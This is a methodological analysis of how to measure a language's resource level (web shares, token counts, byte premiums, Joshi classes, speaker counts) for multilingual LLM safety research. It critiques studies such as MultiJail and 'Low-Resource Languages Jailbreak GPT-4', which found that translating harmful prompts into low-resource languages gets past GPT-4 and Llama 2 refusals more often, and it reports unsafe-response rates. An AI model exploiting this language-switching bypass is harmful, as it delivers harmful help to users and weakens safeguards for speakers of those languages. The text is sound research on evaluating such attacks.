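They replace the older Joshi classes because those classes predate modern language models and the amount of web text in many languages has changed substantially since. FineWeb2 also lets them measure every language in the same way.

The *BYOL* tiers are well suited to deciding what an engineer can do for a language. Inuktitut is in the extreme-low tier, and Chichewa and Māori are in the low tier. But Zamir and colleagues did not draw the boundaries with safety in mind, and they call them indicative. The low tier alone covers a 400-fold range, so a safety study that adopted it would average the unsafe rates of languages with very different amounts of training text.

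FineWeb2 excludes the roughly 40% of documents that its builders' software identified as English. A study that plots English on the same axis as other languages therefore has to take the English figure from another corpus with its own filters.

The counts also depend on the confidence score a page's language label needs for the page to be kept. FineWeb2 trained small models on data selected at different thresholds and found that the best threshold for Swahili removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. This filtering probably helps a model, but a looser threshold could make the measured amount of Swahili on the web nearly three times larger.

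Words are also hard to count in languages such as Thai and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words. FineWeb2 used segmentation software to find the boundaries. Where none existed for a language, it used software made for a related language.

How well FineWeb2 works as a substitute depends on the model. It works very well for Apertus, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues took most of their multilingual text from FineWeb2 and kept its languages in their natural proportions. It could be badly wrong for a commercial model whose developer licensed Korean-language newspapers or paid for new text in Hindi, and an outsider couldn't tell.

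### Borrowing or inferring the mix

Another option is to borrow the published mix of a related model, for example by using GPT-3's figures for a later GPT model. This makes sense if a developer changes its data slowly, but the evidence suggests that developers don't always do so. Hayase and colleagues estimated that languages other than English made up 3.2% of the training data for the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 39.0% for GPT-4o's tokenizer. A tokenizer's data needn't match the model's, but a twelvefold change is a strong reason not to assume that an older model's mix applies to a newer one.

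Those estimates come from one of the substitutes, which uses a tokenizer to infer what text it was trained on. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model closed, so that customers can work out what a query will cost.

Most tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with text split into single bytes and merges the most common adjacent pair into one token. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the merge, for tens of thousands of steps. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, which shows which pair was most common at each step.

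Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tokenizer's data contained only English and German. The pair "th" occurs 10 times per 1,000 bytes of English and once per 1,000 bytes of German, while "ch" occurs 4 times in English and 9 times in German. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ch", then "th" must have been at least as common in the whole mix. Writing *a* for the English share of the data,

*10a + 1(1 − a) ≥ 4a + 9(1 − a)*

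which means that English made up at least 57%. Other merges give other limits, and together they narrow down the answer. Hayase and colleagues do this for 111 languages plus code and several kinds of English text. Because they have only samples of each language rather than the real training data, the limits sometimes conflict, so they choose the mix that breaks them by the smallest total amount.

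They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes of languages. With 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.014 percentage points per language, but the samples in that test came from the same source as the tokenizers' training data. When they used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on general web text, in mixes of ten languages, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points. They call this an extreme mismatch, and the error for a real commercial tokenizer is probably smaller. But even an error of half a point, which would matter little for a language with 10% of the training text, would be as large as the entire share of a language with 0.5%. Most of the languages that safety researchers worry about have very small shares.

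The tokenizer's training data may also differ from the model's. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to GPT-3.5's. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the data behind those merges was not in English, whereas Meta reported only that non-English text made up more than 5% of the model's training data. The added merges were evidently meant to fill a gap in the old tokenizer. OpenAI likewise reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3. The method correctly finds that this tokenizer's data was about 99% English, but OpenAI reported that GPT-3's training data was 93% English, so an estimate based on the tokenizer would miss most of the non-English text.

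The estimates are also too coarse to rank languages for some of the models in safety studies. For the tokenizer of GPT-4, one of the two main models in the MultiJail results, Hayase and colleagues estimate 0.0%, to one decimal place, for Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Bengali. A researcher can't use these figures to plot how safety changes with the amount of training text across the five languages, because all five have the same value. The estimates for GPT-4o are more usable, at 1.6% for Arabic, 0.5% for Bengali, Italian and Vietnamese, and 0.3% for Korean.

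### Bytes, words and tokens

Those figures are shares of bytes, and Bengali needs far more bytes than Italian to express the same thing. The training data therefore contains less content in Bengali than in Italian, even though their shares are similar. Arnett and colleagues measured this difference between languages with translated texts. Their byte premium is the number of bytes a language needs for a given content, divided by the number English needs. Burmese has a premium of 5.10, so a Burmese translation takes up about five times as much storage as the English original.

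Dividing an amount of text by the premium gives its English equivalent. The table below does this for 1,000 megabytes (MB) each of English, Swahili and Bengali, then converts the same text into words and tokens. The premiums are published figures, but the bytes per word and tokens per word are illustrative round numbers.

| | English | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in storage | 1,000 MB | 1,000 MB | 1,000 MB |
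| Byte premium | 1.00 | 1.07 | 2.43 |
| English equivalent | 1,000 MB | 935 MB | 411 MB |
| Bytes per word (assumed) | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Words | 167 million | 143 million | 59 million |
| Tokens per word (assumed) | 1.3 | 2 | 2.5 or 8 |
| Tokens | 217 million | 286 million | 147 or 471 million |

Bengali has two token counts because tokenizers differ. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Bengali will have large pieces of Bengali words in its vocabulary, while one trained on almost none will split each word into small fragments. The Bengali text has the least content of the three languages, but it can have either the fewest tokens or the most, depending on the tokenizer.

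Token counts are the best measure of how much training a model did on a language, but a poorly designed tokenizer can make a language look well-resourced by using more tokens than its text needs. Researchers can safely use token counts to compare two amounts of Bengali under one tokenizer, but to compare Bengali with Italian they should first convert the counts to their English equivalent. Converting the GPT-4o estimates gives 0.47 for Italian, 0.37 for Vietnamese, 0.23 for Korean and 0.21 for Bengali, so Bengali falls from level with Italian to less than half of it. Only the relative sizes of these figures matter, because they no longer add up to 100% with the other languages.

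The premiums are estimates. Their correlations across three collections of translated text are above 0.9, but individual values can look odd. Irish has a premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although the two languages are closely related and share an alphabet. The most likely explanation is that some of the Irish translations didn't match their originals. A premium for a single language is therefore worth checking against a second collection.

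There is also little evidence so far that the conversion improves predictions. Arnett and colleagues tested whether each language's share of the training data predicted ten multilingual models' scores in that language on five benchmarks. Shares adjusted by the premium predicted the scores better than unadjusted ones did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The main reason to convert is therefore that a gigabyte of Georgian contains about as much content as 230 MB of English.

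### Text available and text seen

A corpus can also mislead because models don't read every document exactly once. For any language,

*tokens seen = tokens available × share kept after filtering × average number of passes*

Developers often oversample small languages, which means they repeat text in those languages more often than text in large ones. Suppose a developer has 2 billion tokens of Swahili and 200 billion of Italian, and trains a model on the Swahili five times and the Italian once. Italian has 100 times as many available tokens, but the model sees only 20 times as many Italian tokens as Swahili ones. Neither ratio exactly measures the difference in exposure, because a fifth pass over a page presumably teaches a model less than a new page would. A study should report both ratios if it can get them.

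The Apertus report gives enough detail to estimate the difference. Hernández-Cano and colleagues pretrained the larger model in five stages and listed how many tokens each source contained in each stage. The last column below assumes that they sampled each source in proportion to its size.

| Stage | All tokens seen (trillions) | FineWeb2 tokens available (trillions) | FineWeb2 tokens seen, estimated (trillions) |
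|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.56 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.56 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.56 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The last column adds up to about 5.8 trillion tokens, or 38.5% of the total, which is close to the 40% the developers report for languages other than English. The first three stages used the same FineWeb2 text, so the model went through it about 1.3 times. The last two stages used a smaller selection, which the model went through about once more.

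For the 20 best-resourced languages, the developers selected documents by quality, drawing on the top third in the early stages and only the top tenth in the late ones. The model therefore trained on the best tenth of its French about 2.4 times and never on the worst two-thirds. For the other languages, the developers took random samples of the same sizes, which preserved the balance between languages but not the balance of quality. In both cases, the model trained on only about 55% as many tokens as the full FineWeb2 corpus contains.

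Because that percentage is similar for every language, the order of languages on a curve for Apertus would hardly change. The order would change for a developer who oversampled some languages. After removing near-duplicates, FineWeb2 repeated some documents based on how many copies the web had contained and how good documents with that many copies tended to be, not on the size of the language. This improved the models trained on the data.

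A training mix can unintentionally differ from its sampling weights. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, describes training data in 30 languages from FineWeb2. It weighted each language by the number of characters in the corpus but then sampled whole documents, so languages with long documents got more text than their weights implied. Russian made up 54.2% of the multilingual bytes and had 266 times as much text as Tamil. A researcher who needs the real amounts therefore has to count the sampled text instead of relying on published weights.

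### Did scarce pretraining text cause the safety gap?

Counting training text matters most if the amount of pretraining text drives safety. Shen and colleagues made the best-known case that it does, with the Llama 2 experiments described earlier. They first tested GPT-4 in nine high-resource and ten low-resource languages. (The ten seem to be nine, because a stray comma splits Halh Mongolian in two, and the results list nine.) The harmful rate was between 0% and 2% in every high-resource language and between 25% and 38% in every low-resource one, so the gap itself is not in doubt.

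They then tested whether safety training could close the gap. Training Llama 2 on translated safety examples helped the high-resource languages about twice as much as the low-resource ones. (The paper reports a 23-point improvement for high-resource languages, but its before-and-after rates differ by 20 points.) Training on examples in a single low-resource language didn't help, even in low-resource languages.

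Shen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores responses and the main model learns to produce ones that score well. This lowered the harmful rate by only 2.4 points in the low-resource group. The problem was the reward model, which picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance. They blamed this, too, on scarce pretraining text.

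That explanation is plausible, but the study's design doesn't establish it. The most basic problem is that Shen and colleagues didn't measure the supposed cause, which is how much text Llama 2 had seen in each language. The high-resource group in their training experiments consisted of English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. According to Meta, English made up about 90% of Llama 2's documents, and the other four less than 0.2% each. The five low-resource languages don't appear in Meta's list, so we know only that each made up less than 0.005%. If the amount of pretraining text fully explained the results, English results should differ greatly from those for the other four high-resource languages, but the group average hides whether they do.

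The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant responses, which Llama 2 often produced. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant responses gives the unsafe rate over all prompts only approximately, because both figures are averages over several languages.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high / low | Relevant responses, high / low | Unsafe rate over all prompts, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
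| Before safety training | 77.4% / 80.4% | 33.0% / 24.8% | 25.5% / 19.9% |
| Trained on translated examples | 57.4% / 70.6% | 37.8% / 28.2% | 21.7% / 19.9% |
| Meta's safety-trained version | 35.6% / 57.0% | 90.8% / 36.8% | 32.3% / 21.0% |

Across all prompts, every version of Llama 2 gave unsafe responses less often in the low-resource languages. This is not very reassuring, because the model mostly failed to answer the question. Shen and colleagues had a good reason to exclude such responses, since they wanted to know whether the model refuses when it understands. But their comparison therefore uses only about a quarter to a third of the low-resource responses, and the prompts that Llama 2 followed in Igbo may not be the same ones it followed in French.

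The irrelevant responses are arguably better evidence for their theory than the harmful ones. After Meta's full safety training, the model gave irrelevant responses nearly two-thirds of the time in the low-resource group. It is probably weak in those languages, and scarce pretraining text is the obvious reason.

Poor translation could have affected more than the safety examples, because the same translation model also produced the test prompts and the English versions of the responses. If it translates Kamba badly, the reward model trains on noisy data and the judge scores mistranslated answers. That alone could explain all the low-resource results, even if pretraining played no part.

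Only one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the comparison with ALMA, changed the amount of pretraining text, and it lowered the harmful rate equally in both groups. They say that ALMA's extra training used FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences with about 2,000 per language. At 20 words a sentence, that is about 40,000 words of Hausa, less than a hundredth of the upper limit of *BYOL*'s lowest tier. So little text would be expected to produce a weak result, so the test doesn't support the theory and is at most weak evidence against it.

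A proper test would train several copies of a model that differ only in how much Hausa text they are trained on, give each the same safety examples written by Hausa speakers, and compare their rates of unsafe responses in Hausa. Cutting the French in a model's training data to the level of Hausa would be an even better test, because good translators and safety examples already exist for French. If the model with little French became as unsafe in French as others are in Hausa, scarce text would be the likely cause.

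## Using the Joshi classes

Web shares and token counts measure only how much text a language has, while the Joshi classes also count labelled data, both text and speech. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes to show how unevenly language technology research covers the world's languages. Safety researchers have since adopted the classes as a ready-made scale of resource level, although the paper was not about safety.

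### How Joshi and colleagues built the classes

Joshi et al. measured each language's labelled data by counting datasets in the catalogues of the US-based Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). They measured unlabelled data by counting pages in the language's edition of Wikipedia. Their opening example compares Dutch with Somali. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in the catalogues. Somali had about 18 million native speakers, but only 5,500 articles and two items.

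Joshi and colleagues count each dataset as one item, whatever its size, because datasets come in different units, such as hours of speech or pairs of translated sentences, and because some tasks need far more examples than others. They assume that each dataset represents a certain amount of effort, so the count is a fair measure of effort but a poor measure of how many labelled examples a language has.

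They then plotted the languages by these two counts and divided the plot into six regions. The paper describes the regions in words and draws curves around them, but gives no numerical boundaries. Unlike a MultiJail tier, a Joshi class therefore can't be checked, even with both counts, and researchers can't reliably add missing languages or update old entries.

| Class | Name | Unlabelled text | Labelled data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
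|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some | Almost none | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Not part of the definition | A small set | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence | Too little | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
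| 4 | The Underdogs | About as much as class 5 | A lot, but less than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | A dominant online presence | The most, after heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The Joshi classes, numbered 0 to 5, combine two measures of a language's resources, the amount of unlabelled text and the amount of labelled data. A language can move from class 1 to class 2 when somebody collects a few labelled datasets for it, even if it gains no unlabelled text. Moving from 2 to 3 depends mainly on unlabelled text. Moving from 3 to 4 takes a large body of labelled data, dedicated researchers, and about as much unlabelled text as class 5 languages have. It is therefore wrong to treat the class number as a quantity, because the steps don't add equal amounts of the same resource.

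Even the order of the classes can mislead. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a multilingual test of advanced language models, used the published list to rank 28 languages from high-resource to low-resource. It put Telugu, in class 1, below Wolof, in class 2. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers and far more text online than Wolof, so a ranking by pretraining text would reverse them. The ranking also puts Serbian above Italian and Russian, although all three are in class 4 and the list doesn't rank languages within a class.

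### Looking up a language

Joshi and colleagues published the full list on their project's website as a text file, lang2tax.txt, with a language name and class on each line. Because the list uses names instead of standard language codes, the class a reader finds can depend on which name they search for. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found dialects and alternative names listed as separate languages. Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, is in class 0, while "Sinhalese", another name for it, is in class 1. Slovene is also in class 0, probably because most of its resources are under "Slovenian".

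A careful search tries every common name for a language. If the list has two entries for the language, the higher class is usually more accurate, but it may still be too low because the catalogue items were divided between the two names.

Dialects need similar care. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech recordings, gives Egyptian Arabic class 3, while *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) gives Arabic class 5. A study that tests prompts in Egyptian Arabic but looks up the class for "Arabic" would place the dialect two classes too high.

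The list covers less than half of the world's languages, and a missing language isn't necessarily class 0. *OpenBibleTTS* marks such languages with a dash, which is the safest choice. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, instead rates a missing language as high if at least a million pairs of sentences translated to or from it are publicly available, and low otherwise. A language without a Joshi class can therefore never be in the medium tier.

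### From six classes to three

Safety studies rarely test enough languages to fill all six classes, so they merge classes into broader groups. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) called classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 medium-resource and classes 4 and 5 high-resource. They tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful prompts in English and twelve other languages, four from each group.

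| Tier | Joshi classes | Languages in the tier | Speakers | Languages tested, besides English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0, 1, 2 | 2,432 | 2.3 billion | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani |
| Medium | 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew |
| High | 4, 5 | 25 | 4.1 billion | Chinese, Arabic, Italian, Hindi |

The speaker totals come from the current version of Joshi and colleagues' table. Yong and colleagues give 1.2 billion speakers for the low tier, about half the current total, probably because they used an earlier version. Their figure is worth checking before repeating it.

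There is some evidence for putting a boundary between classes 2 and 3. Ranathunga and de Silva checked which languages mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models of the time, were built to handle. In their own reconstruction of the classes, at least one of the models included every language in classes 3 and 5 and 21 of the 22 in class 4, but only 44% of those in class 2 and 8% of those in class 1. This evidence is partly circular, because mBERT's developers chose the languages with the largest Wikipedias and the classes also depend on Wikipedia, but developers clearly treated languages on either side of the boundary very differently.

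Low- and medium-resource languages differ mostly in how much text they have, while medium- and high-resource languages differ more in labelled data and research. In Yong and colleagues' results, the unsafe rate was between 16% and 53% for every low-tier language and below 15% for every other language. The biggest change is therefore between the low and medium tiers, which fits the theory that text matters more than labelled data. This is weak evidence at most, because each tier has only four languages.

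The low tier is far too broad for four languages to represent it. Yong and colleagues translated their prompts with Google Translate, which they report covered 77 low-resource languages at the time. It did not cover the other 2,300-plus languages in the tier, and most of those probably have less text than the languages it did cover. The results apply to the better-resourced end of the low tier and don't show what a model would do in Dahalo or Warlpiri.

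### Where the classes and web shares disagree

Together, Yong and colleagues and MultiJail cover 17 languages, including English. The three tiers based on Joshi classes match the 2023 Common Crawl tiers for 13 of these languages. The exceptions are Arabic, Korean, Hindi and Bengali. Indonesian, which was in MultiJail's pilot, is a fifth case because its tier by web share has since changed.

| Language | Joshi class | Tier by Joshi class | Tier by web share, 2023 | Tier by web share, November 2024 |
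|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5 | High | Medium | Medium |
| Korean | 4 | High | Medium | Medium |
| Hindi | 4 | High | Medium | Medium |
| Bengali | 3 | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Indonesian | 3 | Medium | Medium | High |

Other languages show the same pattern. Hungarian is in class 4 but makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so it moves from high to medium. Urdu, Afrikaans and Cebuano are in class 3 but well below 0.1% of Common Crawl, so they move from medium to low. Of these languages, only Indonesian has a higher tier under the newer web shares than under its Joshi class.

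For Arabic, Korean and Hindi, labelled data probably explains the difference. By definition, class 5 languages have had massive investment from industry and governments, and class 4 languages have dedicated research communities, but neither the investment nor the research adds many pages to the web. Joshi and colleagues also found that Hindi has an unusually focused group of researchers. Placing all three languages in the high tier is sensible if safety depends on how much work people have put into a language, but they belong in the medium tier if it depends on pretraining text.

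For Bengali, however, the two schemes conflict on how much text there is. Joshi and colleagues describe class 3 languages, which include Bengali, as having a strong web presence, but in 2023 Bengali had less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages. Wikipedia is the likely reason, since a language can have a substantial Wikipedia and still account for very little of the web.

These differences can change how a finding is interpreted. Yong and colleagues, who class Bengali as medium-resource, report that medium-resource languages are much better protected than low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues report that low-resource languages are the least protected, and they include Bengali in that group. A reader who combined the two findings without checking the groupings would count Bengali on both sides of the comparison. Sorting MultiJail's nine non-English languages by Joshi class would also make the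 tiers uneven, with five languages in the high tier (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean), two in the medium (Thai and Bengali) and two in the low (Swahili and Javanese).

### What the counts miss

The size of a language's Wikipedia is a weak measure of how much text the language has. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines that Joshi and colleagues put in class 3 beside Ukrainian and Hebrew, is the clearest example. It has one of the largest Wikipedias in the world because a computer program wrote most of the articles. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that Wikipedia often misrepresents how much unlabelled text a language has, and proposes revising the classes with Common Crawl data, provided the language labels are right.

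Joshi and colleagues had a good reason to use Wikipedia, though. When Ranathunga and de Silva gathered their data in late 2021, Wikipedia had editions in 318 natural languages, while Common Crawl's statistics covered 160. Common Crawl's narrower coverage is a major drawback for a scheme meant to include thousands of languages, but it usually doesn't matter for a safety study of ten or twenty widely written ones.

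The catalogues are a bigger problem. LDC and ELRA charge for membership and for some datasets, which researchers with little money struggle to pay, so many languages have few datasets there. Gujarati and Gorontalo, an endangered language of Indonesia, are both in class 1, but Ranathunga and de Silva found 189 papers that mention Gujarati in the main archive of research on language technology and none that mention Gorontalo. Gujarati has 56 million native speakers and Gorontalo has about a million.

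Ranathunga and de Silva rebuilt the classes to test how much the choice of catalogue matters. They made a cleaner list of 6,420 languages and counted Wikipedia articles instead of pages, because pages include user profiles and discussions. They compared a version based on LDC and ELRA with one that also included datasets from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models.

Adding Hugging Face moved 87 languages to a different class, 84 of them upwards. The other three fell, which suggests that the class boundaries also moved, since extra datasets can't lower a language's count. The 87 are a small share of the 6,420 languages, but Ranathunga and de Silva's reconstruction puts only 286 above class 0, and safety researchers choose most of their test languages from that group. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4. Under Yong and colleagues'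 grouping, adding this one source of datasets would move Welsh from low to medium and Azerbaijani from low to high.

Even the revised classes miss most of the data. In a sample of papers from a 2022 conference on language resources, Ranathunga and de Silva found 56 that presented new datasets, and only five of those had their data in a public repository. Researchers often keep datasets on their own websites or don't release them. Among the Sinhala papers in one survey, about 10% had a dataset in a personal repository and about 1% in a public one. A low count of labelled data can therefore mean that nobody made any, or that people made it and didn't list it.

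### An old list and its repairs

The classes describe language resources as of early 2020, before ChatGPT and before most of the text that current models have learned from. Dataset counts changed quickly even in the first years. Between late 2021 and July 2022, Hugging Face gained 611 datasets for large languages with official or institutional support, but only nine for all languages with small populations. Growth like this barely changes the top and bottom of the list, and probably has the most effect in the middle, where a few datasets can move a language up a class.

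Researchers still use the original list. The 2025 misgendering study puts Welsh in class 1, three years after Ranathunga and de Silva moved it to class 3. The original is easier to cite, and results based on it are easier to compare with older studies, but researchers who rely on it should state that the classes date from 2020.

Some studies change the list for their own purposes. *MLAIRE*, for example, fills gaps in the list with counts of translated sentences. These changes may improve the measure, but two studies that both cite Joshi and colleagues may then put the same language in different groups. A study that adjusts the classes should therefore list the original and adjusted class of every language it moves.

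In 2026, Zamir and colleagues replaced the six classes with four tiers based on word count. The tiers use more recent text data but leave out labelled data, which the classes included. Because the tiers don't correspond to the classes, counting how many languages moved isn't meaningful, though it is for Ranathunga and de Silva's revision.

### When labelled data is the right thing to measure

Labelled data suits questions about what people have built for a language, rather than about the text a model was trained on. The classes track research attention especially well. Joshi and colleagues ranked languages by how often papers at 11 conferences and journals mention them, then averaged the ranks within each class, giving extra weight to the most-mentioned languages. At ACL, the field's leading conference, the average rank was 3 for class 5, 20 for class 4, 63 for class 3, 157 for class 2, 372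 for class 1 and 725 for class 0. The same order held at nine of the other ten venues. Researchers therefore have good reason to use the classes when studying whether neglected languages end up with weaker safeguards, though the mention counts would measure neglect more directly.

Labelled data also matters when a safeguard learns from it. Suppose a company screens messages with a classifier trained on comments that people have marked as abusive. Its accuracy in Hausa may depend heavily on how many of those comments are in Hausa. The Joshi class would be a poor measure of that number because it also counts unrelated labelled data, such as speech recordings and parsed sentences. Counting the Hausa datasets on abusive language would be much better.

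The link is weaker for chatbots. Joshi and colleagues point out that newer models can learn a task from labelled data in a few languages and perform it in others, as long as they have enough unlabelled text in each. If refusals carry over in this way, a shortage of labelled Bengali matters less than a shortage of Bengali text, and web shares or token counts are better measures of resource level.

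The classes can still help separate the two explanations, because some languages rank differently on text and on labelled data. Indonesian has a larger share of Common Crawl than Korean but a lower Joshi class. If a model refuses harmful requests more reliably in Korean than in Indonesian, the amount of web text is unlikely to be the reason, but labelled data or the attention that comes with it could be. One pair would be weak evidence, since companies may also have put more safety work into Korean. A study with ten such pairs would be more informative than another study of languages in which text and labelled data increase together.

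## Using the number of speakers

The number of speakers is the only common measure of resource level that counts people instead of material. Researchers can use it to estimate how many people a model's failures in a language might affect. It is a poor measure of how much training data a model has in that language, because models learn from written text and some large groups of speakers have written very little online.

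### Where the counts come from

Many speaker counts trace back to Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's living languages. According to Ethnologue's *Methodology*, its compilers draw on numerous sources and check them against published work and with a network of volunteer field correspondents. Ethnologue acknowledges that these volunteers can often only point out glaring errors or significant changes.

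Ethnologue's compilers add up a language's speaker figures from each country to get a worldwide total, so one total can mix a recent census with a very old one. Ethnologue's *Why is your total world population significantly lower than the actual population?* explains that the compilers don't automatically project old figures forward to the current year and have no estimate for about 4% of languages.

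Ethnologue publishes two counts, one of first-language (native) speakers and one of all speakers. Ethnologue's *Vladimir Putin, Language Ideology, and Tracking Multilingualism* acknowledges that first-language counts may fall far short of the number of people who use a language. The table gives both counts for the ten MultiJail languages, using the 2026 edition of Ethnologue's *What are the top 200 most spoken languages?* A dash marks a missing figure.

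| Language | First-language speakers (millions) | All speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 372 | 1,493 |
| Chinese (Mandarin) | 988 | 1,183 |
| Arabic (Modern Standard) | 0 | 335 |
| Bengali | 234 | 274 |
| Vietnamese | 86 | 97 |
| Swahili | 4 | 95 |
| Korean | 82 | 82 |
| Thai | 27 | 71 |
| Javanese | – | 69 |
| Italian | 60 | 66 |

Swahili has about 24 times as many total speakers as first-language speakers. It has far fewer first-language speakers than Italian or Korean, but more total speakers than either and almost as many as Vietnamese. If a study ranks languages "by number of speakers" without saying which count it used, readers cannot tell where Swahili ranks. The count of all speakers is usually a better measure of exposure, because a chatbot's answer in Swahili can harm someone who learnt the language at school. But this count is less certain, because researchers have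 not agreed on how well a learner must know a language to count as a speaker.

Arabic's count of zero native speakers is correct for Modern Standard Arabic, because people grow up speaking a local variety and learn the standard language through formal education. Egyptian, Levantine and Sudanese Arabic, the three local varieties with more than 50 million speakers each, together have 181 million first-language speakers. The count for Arabic can therefore be zero or at least 181 million, depending on whether a researcher merges the varieties. Ethnologue keeps them separate. It does the same for Chinese, so its figure of 988 million for Mandarin excludes another 168 million native speakers of Cantonese and its relatives and of Wu, the group that includes Shanghainese.

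### The 285 million Bengali speakers

Deng and colleagues give Bengali "285 million native speakers", which makes the language's high unsafe rate more alarming. Their footnote cites the Wikipedia article on the Bengali ethnic group. A copy of the article from February 2024, a few months after the MultiJail paper came out, gives about 285 million as the group's total population. Deng and colleagues seem to have mistaken the size of the ethnic group for the number of native speakers.

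The MultiJail figure is about 22% higher than Ethnologue's 2026 count of native Bengali speakers, which is 234 million. It is much closer to counts of all Bengali speakers. Ethnologue's total is 274 million, and Wanyoike (2026), in *The most spoken languages worldwide*, reports 284 million from Statista's data for 2025. The number of speakers did not fall by ten million in a year, so the difference between those two totals must come from revisions or methods.

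The encyclopedia figure was also unstable. In January 2022 *Bengalis* gave the total population as about 400 million, although the country figures beneath it added up to about 283 million. Another copy, Wikipedia's *Bengalis*, puts the total back at 285 million, most of it from Bangladesh's 2022 census (163.5 million) and India's 2011 census (97.2 million).

This doesn't undermine Deng and colleagues' point that a language can have little text online and still have a very large number of speakers. But researchers who need a speaker count should take it from a source that counts speakers, and give the edition and the type of count. Ethnologue sells a $249 file with both types of count for the 200 largest languages.

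### Do more speakers produce more text?

The argument for treating the number of speakers as a dose would be roughly that when more people speak a language, more of them write online, so developers collect more text in it, and a model trained on more of that text refuses harmful requests more reliably. The last step is uncertain, as the Llama 2 experiments showed. A speaker count also depends on the first step, while a measure of text does not.

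Zamir and colleagues picked out Icelandic, which has few speakers, for its strong web presence. They also found that Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, and Kituba, from the Congo basin, have millions of speakers but little text. They concluded that speaker population and the amount of text are "not strictly correlated".

Across thousands of languages, the number of speakers probably predicts the amount of text to some extent. English and Mandarin have the most speakers and a lot of text, while most languages with a few hundred speakers have almost none. Three exceptions don't disprove this overall pattern, and "not strictly correlated" is a weak claim. However, a safety study typically has ten or twenty languages, most of them with many speakers, and a rough tendency is little help in ranking them by how much text they have.

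Languages with similar numbers of speakers can have very different amounts of training data. Tagalog has 87 million speakers and Korean has 82 million, but Korean's share of Common Crawl was 84 times as large as Tagalog's in the March 2026 crawl. OBDILCI estimates that the two languages have nearly equal shares of the whole web, but a model trained on Common Crawl still gets far more Korean text than Tagalog.

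Money probably explains some of the exceptions. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) tried to predict how many research papers deal with each language. The approximate GDP of a language's users predicted this with substantially less error than the number of users did, although the two tend to rise together. This is only indirect evidence about the amount of web text in a language, but wealth pays for computers, internet access and schools as well as research. Icelandic, the national language of a rich country, is consistent with this explanation.

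People also don't always write in the language they speak. Nigerian Pidgin has 121 million speakers, more than Vietnamese, but many of them presumably write in English. Adding a million such speakers could leave the amount of Pidgin text almost unchanged.

### Weighting unsafe rates by speakers

Once a study has an unsafe rate for each language, speaker counts become useful for estimating how many people are exposed to the risk. If every speaker of the nine non-English MultiJail languages sent GPT-4 one prompt from the set as a plain question, the number of unsafe responses in each language would be its speaker count multiplied by the unsafe rate that Deng and colleagues measured for it.

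| Language | All speakers (millions) | GPT-4's unsafe rate | Unsafe responses (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,183 | 3.49% | 41.3 |
| Bengali | 274 | 12.70% | 34.8 |
| Arabic | 335 | 3.49% | 11.7 |
| Javanese | 69 | 11.43% | 7.9 |
| Swahili | 95 | 6.35% | 6.0 |
| Vietnamese | 97 | 4.76% | 4.6 |
| Thai | 71 | 5.08% | 3.6 |
| Korean | 82 | 3.81% | 3.1 |
| Italian | 66 | 2.54% | 1.7 |
| All nine | 2,272 | 5.0% | 114.7 |

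The speaker-weighted unsafe rate is 5.0%, compared with 6.0% when every language counts equally. The weighted rate is lower because Chinese, which has a fairly low unsafe rate, makes up more than half of the speakers. Chinese still accounts for the most unsafe responses in the table. Bengali has only 12% of the speakers but accounts for 30% of the unsafe responses. Javanese has almost the same unsafe rate as Bengali but accounts for less than a quarter as many unsafe responses, because it has far fewer speakers.

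Counting only first-language speakers would cut the Swahili figure from 6.0 million to about 0.25 million and remove Arabic, which is a good reason to count all speakers here.

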